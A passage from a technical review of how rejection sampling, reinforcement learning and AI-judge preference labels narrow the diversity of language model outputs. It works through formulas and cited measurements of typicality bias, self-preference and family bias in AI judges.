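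That conclusion depends on drawing a separate taste for each candidate, as if a different person had scored each one. Suppose every candidate is either A or E, 60% of people give A a weight of 2 and E a weight of 1, and the other 40% do the reverse. With separate tastes and many candidates, the average weights are 1.6 for A and 1.4 for E, so the odds of A rise by a seventh in every round and E eventually disappears. If one person instead compares all the candidates in a set, the minority keeps choosing E as it becomes rare, and the shares settle at 80% A and 20% E. This second case is closer to a person picking one picture out of four. It also suggests that developers could preserve variety by using several judges with stable, different tastes, provided each judge chooses from a full set of candidates and the judges' scores aren't averaged first.

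Zhao and colleagues also show that the loop without reference data is unstable. If A and E have the same reward, A stays five times as likely as E indefinitely. If E's reward is 0.01 higher, the model eventually produces only E, although even with many candidates E needs about 160 rounds to become as likely as A. Mixing in reference data guarantees stability if it makes up more than (K − 1)/K of the training data, which is 75% for K = 4. A smaller share may also work, since the proof gives only a sufficient condition.

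### Measurements on language models

Rejection sampling became a common way to improve mathematical reasoning after Yuan and colleagues (2023) used it in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They sampled solutions to grade-school maths problems, kept correct ones that used different calculations, and fine-tuned models on them. LLaMA-7B reached 49.3% accuracy when trained on samples pooled from several models, compared with 35.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy improved more when the training set had more distinct solutions per problem. Yuan and colleagues did not measure how varied the trained model's own solutions were.

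In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) ran several rounds of self-training, using fine-tuning on selected samples, preference training or both. They found that benchmark accuracy improved while the solutions became less varied and performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems got worse. A developer who tracks only benchmark accuracy can therefore miss that a model is narrowing.

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *MusaCoder* that a single round of selection cut the entropy of a model's output to about a tenth of its earlier value. They were training models to write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on graphics processors. Their system compiled and ran every sample, discarded the incorrect ones, and at first kept only the best program for each task. They describe this as a preliminary experiment and give no further figures. The experiment also does not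 separate the effect of preferring the best program from the effect of showing the model only one solution per task.

Their replacement keeps several correct programs. It groups the programs by features such as their structure and use of memory, keeps four to eight from across the groups, and picks one at random for each pass over the data. Cheng and colleagues say that this slowed the loss of entropy, but they don't report the entropy it reached. They report a comparison with skipping rejection sampling altogether:

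| Training before reinforcement learning | Average accuracy | pass@8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without rejection sampling | 75.1% | 82.6% |
| With several correct programs per task | 79.4% | 84.8% |

Both scores improved, so the step did not make the model more reliable on some tasks by making it unable to solve others. The comparison can't show how much the extra programs contributed, because it has no row for the version that kept only one program.

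Yue and Qu's geometry study had a similar result. They kept up to four solutions for each hard training problem, spread over different sources and lengths, and two for each easier one. On easy and medium test problems, accuracy when the model always chose the most likely token rose from 51.8% to 57.3%, while pass@16 hardly changed, from 89.9% to 90.4%. Selecting samples by score thus made the model more accurate without visibly reducing coverage. Their earlier recipes, which kept every correct solution, only the highest-scoring one or a targeted mixture, are hard to compare with this one because results varied between runs. Keeping every correct solution gave 60.1% accuracy in one run and 55.7% in another, a difference as large as most of the effects being compared.

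Yue and Qu also measured how a scorer treats rare correct answers. For 441 hard problems, they sampled 16 solutions each and had a trained verifier pick the best. The verifier picked a correct solution 15% of the time when only one of the 16 was correct, 27% when two were, and 68% when three or more were. It did better than random choice, which would have scored 6%, 12.5% and 46%. Problems with only one correct sample are also the hardest to judge, and training on the verifier's picks for these problems would mostly teach the model wrong answers. When only one sample was correct, weighted voting, which adds up the verifier's scores for identical answers, chose the correct answer just 5% of the time.

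### Does reinforcement learning reduce what a model can solve?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards resembles rejection sampling in small, continuous steps. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) tested how this training affects coverage, the range of problems a model can solve. The trained models solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods mostly make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, while reducing its coverage.

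One explanation is that training samples each problem only a few times. If a base model solves a problem on 0.5% of attempts, it has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. But a training group of eight attempts has only a 4% chance of containing a success, so the model rarely gets a positive signal on that problem. Meanwhile, updates on other problems also change how the model answers this one. If they happen to reduce its success rate to 0.01%, single-attempt accuracy on the problem drops by only half a percentage point, which gains on other problems easily offset in the average, but the chance of success in 256 attempts drops to 2.5%.

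Later work disputes both the measure and how general the result is. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) objects that with enough attempts a base model will reach some right answers through wrong reasoning. Its stricter measure counts a correct answer only if a language model also accepts the reasoning, and on this measure the trained models stayed ahead even with many attempts. The geometry audit makes the objection plausible, since so few of the correct answers in it had sound derivations. However, the stricter measure relies on a model to recognise sound reasoning, so it may undercount unusual but valid solutions.

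*ProRL* (2025) reports that much longer reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks, with a KL penalty and occasional resets of the reference model, produced correct solutions to some problems that the base model never solved. This contradicts the claim that reinforcement learning can only select from solutions the base model can already produce, but it doesn't show that ordinary, shorter runs avoid narrowing the model.

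The 2026 studies also suggest that the effect of reinforcement learning varies by setting. In the GPU-kernel work, it raised pass@8 from 84.8% to 93.2%, although eight attempts are too few to show what happens with hundreds. In the geometry work, two runs of reinforcement learning left pass@16 unchanged and did not change single-attempt accuracy beyond noise. The narrowing that Yang Yue and colleagues found is therefore common with this training but not inevitable.

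### Remedies at the selection step

The simplest remedy is to remove duplicates, so that each distinct correct answer to a prompt enters the training data once. In the five-answer example, A appears at least once in nearly every set of 16 samples and E in 74% of them. Removing duplicates lowers the ratio of A to E in the training data as a whole from 5 to 1.4 and raises the effective number from 4.28 to 4.97. With only four samples per prompt, the effective number rises to 4.6. Removing duplicates makes rare correct answers a larger share of the training data, whereas a perfect filter can only preserve the ratios between correct answers.

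Whether removing duplicates works depends on how a duplicate is defined. If only exact copies are removed, a hundred phrasings of A all remain and the odds barely change. Comparing the calculations in a solution or the structure of a program comes closer to comparing ideas. Removing duplicates also gives more weight to errors that pass the filter, because flawed solutions tend to differ from each other. If 95 of 100 accepted solutions are spread across three sound methods and the other five are flawed in five different ways, keeping one solution per method raises the flawed share from 5% of the data to more than half.

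A cap on the number of samples per problem reduces a different imbalance, the one between easy and hard problems. With 16 attempts per problem, a problem the model solves 90% of the time contributes about 14 correct solutions, and one it solves 5% of the time contributes about 0.8 on average. Without a cap, easy problems dominate the data, and training does little to preserve the model's ability on hard ones. A cap of four reduces the imbalance from 18 to 1 to about 5 to 1. Choosing the four at random keeps the mix of correct solutions to each problem the same on average, whereas taking the four highest-scoring ones brings back much of the narrowing from best-of-n. Yue and Qu compromise by taking the highest-scoring solution from each of several groups.

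Keeping all distinct correct answers avoids ranking them, but sometimes quality matters beyond correctness, as with the speed of a GPU kernel. In such cases, accepting every program that runs fast enough narrows the model less than ranking programs by speed. The accepted programs all score equally, so by the theorem of Ferbach and colleagues, repeated rounds preserve their relative proportions. However, the model's programs may be slower on average than if the developer trained it only on the fastest one.

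If the developer can draw several samples each time someone uses the model, a scorer can select among them then, instead of the selection being trained into the model. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes a method that keeps best-of-n in use after training and trains the model to supply good candidates for it. The model learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones, and it gains more from variety when n is larger. This suits a model that always runs with a scorer, but a user who sees only one sample gets a more varied answer that no scorer has selected. The section on rewarding variety covers other methods, which leave the selection as it is and reward the model directly for rare correct answers.

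## How AI judges' preferences narrow a model

When no program can check an answer, developers need people or an AI judge to decide which answers are better. An AI judge is faster and cheaper than people, and its decisions determine which answers the model being trained learns to give more often.

### How developers make AI preference data

Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, divides AI-judge feedback into three stages. The model in training, or a stronger one, writes several candidate answers to each prompt. A judge then receives the prompt, the candidates and some instructions or written principles, and gives a verdict. Finally, developers turn the verdicts into rewards for single answers, preference pairs or longer rankings.

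An early example of AI feedback is Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. Its developers wrote principles in ordinary language, and a model used them to criticise and revise answers and to produce preference labels. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) describes Constitutional AI as the first work on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), although Constitutional AI also used human labels. GPT-4 annotated UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset. "RLAIF vs. RLHF", by Lee and colleagues, used off-the-shelf language models as annotators.

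A verdict can be a choice or a probability. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a judge that replies with "A" or "B" can also provide a probability if the probabilities of those two tokens are rescaled to add up to one. If they are 0.44 and 0.36, the label is 55% to 45%. A developer who keeps only the choice records a win for the first answer, just as they would if the label were 99% to 1%.

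The candidate answers also matter, because a judge can only choose among them. *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) found that preference training works better when the candidates are both good and varied.

### One judge in place of many people

Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer E and 40 prefer E. If a different person labels each comparison, about 40% of the labels favor E. An AI judge that always picks the majority's favorite would choose A every time, so none of the labels would reflect the minority's preference.

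The usual test of a judge, its agreement with human labels, doesn't detect this. The judge agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agree only 52% of the time. The judge therefore scores higher than a human annotator would, even though it ignores the minority's preference.

Human labels alone don't protect minority tastes either. Skobelev and colleagues cite work showing that pooling labels from people with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, which ranks an answer by how often it beats the alternatives. They also cite an argument that a single reward may not be able to represent a population with divided preferences. But human labels still contain the disagreement, so a developer can look for it, and the disagreement keeps the difference in reward between A and E small.

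*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how far an AI judge's preferences can differ from those of readers who disagree with one another. Seven students of English and psychology each compared 60 pairs of short stories. Each pair had one story from a reasoning model (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and one from an older or less reasoning-focused model by the same developer. The judge combined several Llama and Qwen configurations, chosen for how well they matched human ratings of earlier stories.

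| Comparison | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Judge's choices for the reasoning model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, automatic reasoning effort, against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort, against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% |
| All 60 pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The totals aren't quite comparable, because the readers' figure is a share of individual votes, while the judge gave one verdict per pair. Counting only the majority choice in each pair would make the readers look more decisive. If each vote had an independent 55.2% chance of going to the reasoning model, a majority of seven readers would choose it in about 61% of pairs. That is still far below the judge's 98.3%, and on the DeepSeek stories the judge and the readers leaned in opposite directions.

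The readers agreed with each other on only 53.9% of judgments, barely more than chance. They could have had different tastes, or they could have been guessing. The paper argues for different tastes, partly because most readers' overall choices matched their ratings on specific qualities, such as engagement. That is weak evidence, since a reader who picked a story at random and then rated it higher on everything would show the same pattern. The differences in how often readers chose the reasoning model are more convincing. One chose it in 36.7% of pairs and another in 80%. If all seven had the same slight preference for it, nearly all of their percentages would fall between about 42% and 68%.

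The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, which partly explains its preference for GPT-5. Sentence length doesn't explain the DeepSeek result, because the two models in that comparison write sentences of similar length. The study didn't train a model on the judge's verdicts, but a developer who did would be using labels that nearly always favor the same kind of story, for pairs on which readers were divided.

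### Judging answers that people rate alike

"Artificial Hivemind" includes a larger test of judges. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to 50 open-ended prompts, and 25 human preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared these with scores from six reward models and four AI judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to each answer. The correlation with average human ratings was weaker among answers that people rated about equally and among answers that people disagreed about.

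They interpret this as poor calibration on answers of similar quality, but some of the drop would occur even if the judges were just as accurate on those answers. Suppose the true quality of answers has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the judge's errors have the same standard deviation, and the average of 25 human ratings has an error of 0.2 points. The correlation between the judge's scores and the average human ratings is then 0.66. If the standard deviation of quality is only 0.2 points and the judge's errors stay the same, the correlation falls to 0.26. The correlation may drop for a similar reason among answers with very mixed ratings, because their averages tend to lie near the middle of the scale.

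A correlation also doesn't measure how far apart the judge's scores are, which matters most for diversity. If a judge's scores for equally good answers differed only by tiny random amounts, the correlation would be near zero and the judge would do little harm. The correlation could be the same if those scores differed widely, but the judge would then push the model strongly towards some of the answers. Jiang and colleagues argue that current reward models give diverging scores to answers that people like equally. Measuring the spread of scores within a group of such answers would test this more directly.

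### Typicality bias

A judge's preferences narrow a model fastest if they favor what the model already tends to write. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human preferences have this tendency. They point to psychological research in which people like familiar, easily processed material and find it more believable. Typicality bias is a preference for more expected text over less expected text of equal quality. Their model of it is

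r(y) = quality(y) + α log p₀(y)

Here p₀(y) is the probability of the answer under a base model, and α is the strength of the bias. (A further term depends only on the prompt and cancels out.)

The KL penalty splits into the same two terms as reverse KL did in distillation, so it already contains a reward for typical text, balanced by an equal reward for entropy. With typicality bias, the whole training objective becomes

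average quality + (α + β) Σ q(y) log p₀(y) + β H(q)

The bias strengthens the pull towards typical text but adds nothing to the entropy term. Substituting the biased reward into the formula for p∗ gives

p∗(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) exp( quality(y)/β )

Among answers of equal quality, training therefore raises the old probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature over whole answers. If α equals β, training squares the probabilities before rescaling them, just as sampling a teacher at T = 0.5 did, and the effective number for the five answers falls from 4.28 to 3.01.

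The derivation uses one model, p₀, both as the reference for the KL penalty and to measure typicality. In practice, the reference is usually the fine-tuned model, while typicality is measured with a base model. The optimum is then proportional to the fine-tuned model's probability times the base model's probability to the power α/β. If the two models favor different answers, a small typicality bias may make the distribution more even before a larger one narrows it.

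### How large the bias is

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether people gave higher helpfulness ratings to the answer with the higher probability under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

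These numbers can't go straight into the exponent. The estimates use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the average times the number of tokens. For answers of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token is equivalent to 0.0057 for the whole answer. The difference is large:

| Use of α = 0.57, for answers of 100 tokens | β | Exponent | Effective number of answers |
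| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As a whole-answer value | 0.1 | 6.7 | 1.20 |
| Converted from per-token | 0.1 | 1.06 | 4.21 |
| Converted from per-token | 0.001 | 6.7 | 1.20 |

The table treats each of the five answers as a single text. The measured bias is therefore enough to severely reduce diversity when the KL penalty is very weak, but it has little effect at β = 0.1 unless the answers are short.

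The estimate of typicality bias may also include real differences in quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and if the clearer one is also more predictable, the calculation counts people's preference for clarity as typicality bias. Length could have a similar effect, since the later parts of a long answer are often easier to predict.

The HelpSteer data measure human bias, so they don't directly give α for an AI judge. In a second test, Zhang and colleagues used four preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled. They counted how often a base model gave the preferred answer a higher likelihood than the rejected one. With five base models, the share was 4 to 12 percentage points above the 50% expected by chance. GPT-4's labels therefore also tend to favor more typical answers. But the test doesn't control for quality, and better answers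 may simply be more likely. It also can't show whether GPT-4 is more biased than people, because the human-labeled datasets contain different prompts and answers.

The short-story experiment is evidence against a simple version of the theory, in which AI judges prefer text that is more predictable to them. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the judges, nearly always preferred the stories by reasoning models, even though they were less predictable to it. It may still have had a bias towards typical text that something else, such as sentence style, outweighed.

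### How DPO uses a verdict

Even a slight preference can have a large effect once training acts on it. The standard model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning:

P(A beats E) = σ( r(A) − r(E) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. In DPO, as the first section explained, β log( q(y)/p₀(y) ) takes the place of the reward, with q now standing for the model in training. For a pair with winner w and loser l, the loss is

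−log σ( β log( q(w)/p₀(w) ) − β log( q(l)/p₀(l) ) )

The loss falls as the winner gains probability relative to the loser. Each pair affects the model strongly at first, and less once the model has separated the two answers.

Suppose the data contain many comparisons between A and E, and A wins a share s of them. The average loss is lowest when the model's implied chance of A winning is also s, which gives

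q(A)/q(E) = ( p₀(A)/p₀(E) ) · ( s/(1 − s) )^(1/β)

With β = 1, the odds of A over E would change by the same factor as the verdicts suggest. A smaller β raises that factor to a higher power. Starting from odds of 5 to 1, the optimum is:

| Share of verdicts for A | Odds of A over E, β = 1 | Odds of A over E, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 52% | 5.4 | 11 |
| 55% | 6.1 | 37 |
| 60% | 7.5 | 288 |
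| 100% | no limit | no limit |

In the last row, a perfectly consistent judge picks A every time. The loss then keeps falling as the odds of A grow, so the objective sets no limit on them. In practice, developers end training after a limited number of steps. Training on the judge's probabilities instead of its choices would also limit the odds. For example, a label of 55% to 45% leads to odds of 37 at β = 0.1. However, those probabilities express the judge's confidence, which may not match the share of people who would choose each answer.

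The table also shows that replacing people with a judge causes only part of the narrowing. When 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer E, training at β = 0.1 on human labels that match this split still leaves E with about 0.3% of the two answers' combined probability.

DPO can make the winning answer less common, because its loss depends only on the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's. If the winner, A, falls from 40% to 30% and the loser, E, falls from 8% to 0.08%, the loss improves. The probability they lose goes to answers that weren't in the pair, which may be good answers or nonsense. DPO's effect on overall diversity therefore has to be measured, and the section on training stages gives measurements for Olmo 3.

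### Narrow targets

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that diversity collapse is the expected result of optimising the objective correctly, not a failure of the algorithm. Their argument rests mainly on the odds formula in the first section, which also shows what a judge would have to do to prevent the collapse.

Equal scores would not be enough, because they leave A five times as likely as E. For the two to end up equally likely, E's reward would have to be higher by exactly

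β log( p₀(A)/p₀(E) )

which is 0.16 at β = 0.1. In terms of verdicts, the judge would have to prefer E 54% of the time. A judge with a typicality bias does the opposite and makes the gap larger.

GX-Chen and colleagues also find that other penalties don't reliably solve the problem. An entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty makes answers with equal rewards equally likely, but unequal rewards still lead to exponential differences. A forward-KL penalty has a different optimum, which follows from setting the derivative of the objective to zero:

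q(y) = β p₀(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

Here Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. This formula reduces rare answers less severely than an exponential does. But suppose A's reward is 0.1 and the other four answers get zero. At β = 0.001, A still gets 99.4% of the probability, and the effective number of answers is 1.05. Forward KL kept more variety in distillation because it measured the distance to the teacher, but here it is only a weak penalty added to a reward that favors one answer.

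These results describe the optimum, where a larger β preserves more diversity but gives a smaller gain in reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* likewise describes the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. However, the summarisation runs by Kirk and colleagues did not follow this pattern.

### Does the labeller matter?

The claim that AI judges narrow a model more than human annotators do is an inference from how judges label answers and how training uses those labels. The cleanest test would be to train the same model on the same pairs of answers, once with human labels and once with AI labels, and compare output diversity, but a brief search found no such experiment.

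*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) comes closest to testing whether AI judges' preferences narrow a model, but it measured win rates rather than diversity. It compares ordinary training on a mixture of AI and "human" labels with methods that correct for bias in the AI labels. Giving the "human" labels more weight produced the best results among the methods without ideal labels. In one test, a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, stood in for the human annotators and also decided the win rates, so a model could score well by learning Qwen3-1.7B's preferences.

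Preference training can reduce diversity without any AI labels, as Kirk and colleagues showed for summaries, so an experiment on AI judges would need to compare AI labels with human ones. It would need a suitable β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If the penalty is very weak, both kinds of label could reduce the model to nearly one answer, which would hide any difference between them. The experiment should also include prompts on which people disagree, because a single judge can erase a minority view only where one exists. To test typicality bias separately, researchers would need to compare human and AI preferences on pairs of equally good answers.

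### The case for AI labels

Developers use AI judges mainly because collecting large numbers of human labels is slow and expensive. Another reason is consistency. *Foundations of Large Language Models* describes AI feedback as generally more consistent than human feedback, and Song notes that human annotators often disagree too much on complex reasoning and coding tasks to provide a good training signal.

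Consistency is valuable when one answer really is better. If each person recognises the better answer 70% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of seven people is right 87% of the time. A single verdict from an AI judge with 87% accuracy is just as reliable. In this case, the disagreement that the judge removes is mostly error, and the answers that training makes less common are mostly worse ones.

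AI labels can also be about as good as human labels, but good agreement on easy comparisons doesn't show that a judge can be trusted on close ones. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* cites several studies in which language models' judgments agreed closely with people's. The short-story judge also did reasonably well on an older set of 97 stories with larger differences in quality. Its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with average human ratings, though this is probably optimistic because the researchers used the same stories to choose its configuration. On overall preference between the two DeepSeek models' stories, however, it agreed with the readers only 30% of the time.

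Song describes several ways to make judges more reliable, including combining verdicts from different models and having judges debate to a consensus. These methods assume that there is a correct verdict and that disagreement is noise. That is reasonable for a proof or a factual question, but for a story or a contested political question, a consensus among judges may remove disagreement that a developer would want to preserve. *Foundations of Large Language Models* similarly recommends AI feedback for well-defined tasks and human feedback for values and subjective preferences. A developer who uses a judge for both can still record near-ties as ties, so that a 52% preference doesn't enter the training data as a clear win.

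## When the judge and the student are too similar

A judge that shares a developer, training text or blind spots with a student is more likely to favor the student's most common answers, which is the kind of preference that narrows the student's outputs fastest. Most research on such judges is about whether they distort comparisons between finished models. Only one of the studies below measured diversity during training, so the link to diversity has to be inferred from the others.

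### Kinds of similarity

The simplest case is a model that judges its own answers. Self-preference is its tendency to rate them above equally good answers from other models. A strong model may also choose its own answers because they are better, which doesn't count as self-preference.

A judge and a student can also be related through training, if one is a fine-tuned version of the other or was trained on the other's text. Or they may belong to the same family, such as Llama or Qwen, whose members share a design and much of their pretraining data. A judge with family bias favors answers from models in its own family over equally good answers from other models. Two models with no known connection may still make the same mistakes.

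Choosing a judge from another model family rules out only some of the ways a judge and student can be too similar. Olmo 3's Instruct models come from a different developer than the GPT models, but they were trained on GPT-written text and then on preference pairs that a GPT model judged.

### CAPA, a measure of shared errors

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity by the overlap in two models' mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Simple agreement would be misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), corrects for this:

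c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) m

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the two models' probabilities for option o, and a₁ and a₂ are their average probabilities for the correct option. The factor m is the average of 1/(number of options − 1), the chance that two wrong options picked at random are the same. CAPA is 0 when two models agree only as much as independent models of the same accuracy would.

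Two models that always choose with certainty and get 80% of four-option questions right have a chance agreement of 0.653. If they give the same wrong answers to the same questions, their CAPA is 1. If they fail on the same questions but choose different wrong options, it is 0.42, and if they never fail on the same question, it is −0.15. Error consistency, an older measure, would be 1 in the second case because it depends only on whether each model was right.

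CAPA can miss similarity between uncertain models. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to the correct option and 10% to each of three wrong options on every question. Its CAPA with an exact copy of itself is 0, because its errors follow no pattern.

Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models with 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard problems in 14 fields. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. They used the chosen options to calculate CAPA, the measure of similarity between judge and model. Each judge then marked the free answers right or wrong without seeing the solution. All nine judges passed more answers from models that were more similar to them, and the correlation between similarity and pass rate averaged 0.84. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B,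 although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

Accuracy explains part of the correlation, because models that resemble a capable judge also tend to be more accurate. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was 0.60 to 0.65 for the five judges below 30 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for the four larger ones.

Because these questions have right answers, the result probably reflects knowledge as much as taste. A judge has no basis for rejecting a mistake it would make itself. In training, it would reward errors it shares with the student and could penalise correct answers it doesn't recognise as correct.

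### Preference leakage

A student can come to resemble a judge from another model family by training on the judge's text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favor such students. Three teachers, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of two students, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each teacher's answers. They started from the base versions so that earlier fine-tuning on other models' text would not interfere. The teachers then judged the students in pairs on two sets of test prompts.

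Their preference leakage score measures how much better a student does under its own teacher:

score for one student = (W_own − W_mean) / W_mean

W_own is the student's win rate when its own teacher judges, and W_mean is the average of its win rates under the two teachers. The final score averages over both students. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, the score is 20%.

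| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both teachers judge the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students can't produce a high score by itself. All the high scores come from pairs that include Gemini, while GPT-4o and Llama show almost no bias against each other's students. GPT-4o and Llama may prefer similar answers despite having different developers, or Gemini may favor its own student unusually strongly. The score averages over both judges, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

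Leakage grew with the share of the judge's text in the training data and was strongest for the smallest students. A developer who uses one model as both teacher and judge may therefore narrow the student's outputs toward that model's style twice. Fine-tuning trains the student to imitate the style, and preference training then rewards the answers that show it most clearly.

### Which judges favor their own answers

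Estimates of self-preference depend on how researchers establish that two answers are equally good. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings. Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored their own and each other's answers, and trained annotators scored the same answers. A regression predicted each judge's score from the human score, with one term for the judge's own answers and another for answers from models in its family.

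GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings predicted. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than predicted, mainly on faithfulness to the source. The GPT and Claude judges also favored models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The self-preference was about 0.02 on a scale where most average scores were between 0.90 and 1. This is small but comparable to the gap between the leading models.

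In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced human ratings with the combined verdict of three other language models. Their measure subtracts the win rate these judges give a model from the win rate the model gives itself. The difference was much smaller for larger models. It was 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.4 for the 70B version, and among Qwen2.5 models it fell from 41.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 2.1 at 14 billion.

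But poor judgement could produce the same pattern. If the reference judges give a weak model 5% of the wins and the model itself chooses at random, it gives itself 50%, which counts as 45 points of self-preference. In a further test, another model rewrote both sets of answers in a single style, and the difference for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. This suggests that much of the bias comes from style, provided the rewriting didn't also even out the quality of the answers.

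In a larger comparison, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that some models favored their own answers and others were biased against them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 other models to 100 prompts, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged equal pairs in both orders. A model's bias score was how often it chose its own answer in both orders, minus how often it chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own.

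| Judge | Own answer chosen both times | Baseline | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed little preference either way. Little preference doesn't always indicate a fair judge. Llama 3.2 3B almost never picked the same answer when the order of the answers changed, so its verdicts depended mainly on position.

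The equal pairs are also only roughly equal. The two reference judges differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, about twice the allowed margin. The baseline also does not remove the effect of a general preference that the judge's own answers happen to match. A judge that scores bulleted lists highly and also writes them will appear to favor its own answers. Whether it favors its own answers or lists in general matters little for training, because it rewards the lists either way.

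### Family bias and familiar text

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured family bias without letting any judge score its own answers. They used Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from all four families compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders, and made 9,312 judgments.

Awuni and colleagues measured each judge's bias toward its own model family by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The difference was also 7.6 points for Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. The more obvious calculation, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, confuses bias with quality. It made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost neutral, mainly because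 Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

Swapping the order of the answers reversed 55.4% of the verdicts. Awuni and colleagues counted these as ties, which removes the effect of position but may also hide some family bias. Among verdicts that stayed the same in both orders, the average lift was 21.1 points instead of 6.7, but that subset overrepresents the more consistent judges.

Familiarity may explain much of the bias. Judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from their own family as to text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference in probability to a regression, the effect of family membership fell by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes the bias, since a third factor could both make text more predictable to a judge and lead the judge to favor it.

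### From familiar text to lost diversity

None of these studies derives what a preference for familiar text would do to a student's diversity. The following derivation is an inference from the formula for p∗, not a measured result. Let p_J(y) be the judge's own probability of answer y, and suppose the judge's score is

r(y) = quality(y) + α log p_J(y)

This has the same form as typicality bias, but with the judge's probability in place of a base model's. Among answers of equal quality, the optimum of reward training with a KL penalty is then

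p∗(y) ∝ p₀(y) p_J(y)^k, where k = α/β

Training multiplies the student's distribution by a power of the judge's. The result depends on how the judge's habits line up with the student's and on the power k, as the five-answer example shows:

| Judge's own distribution | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical to the student's | 3.01 | 2.15 | 1.27 |
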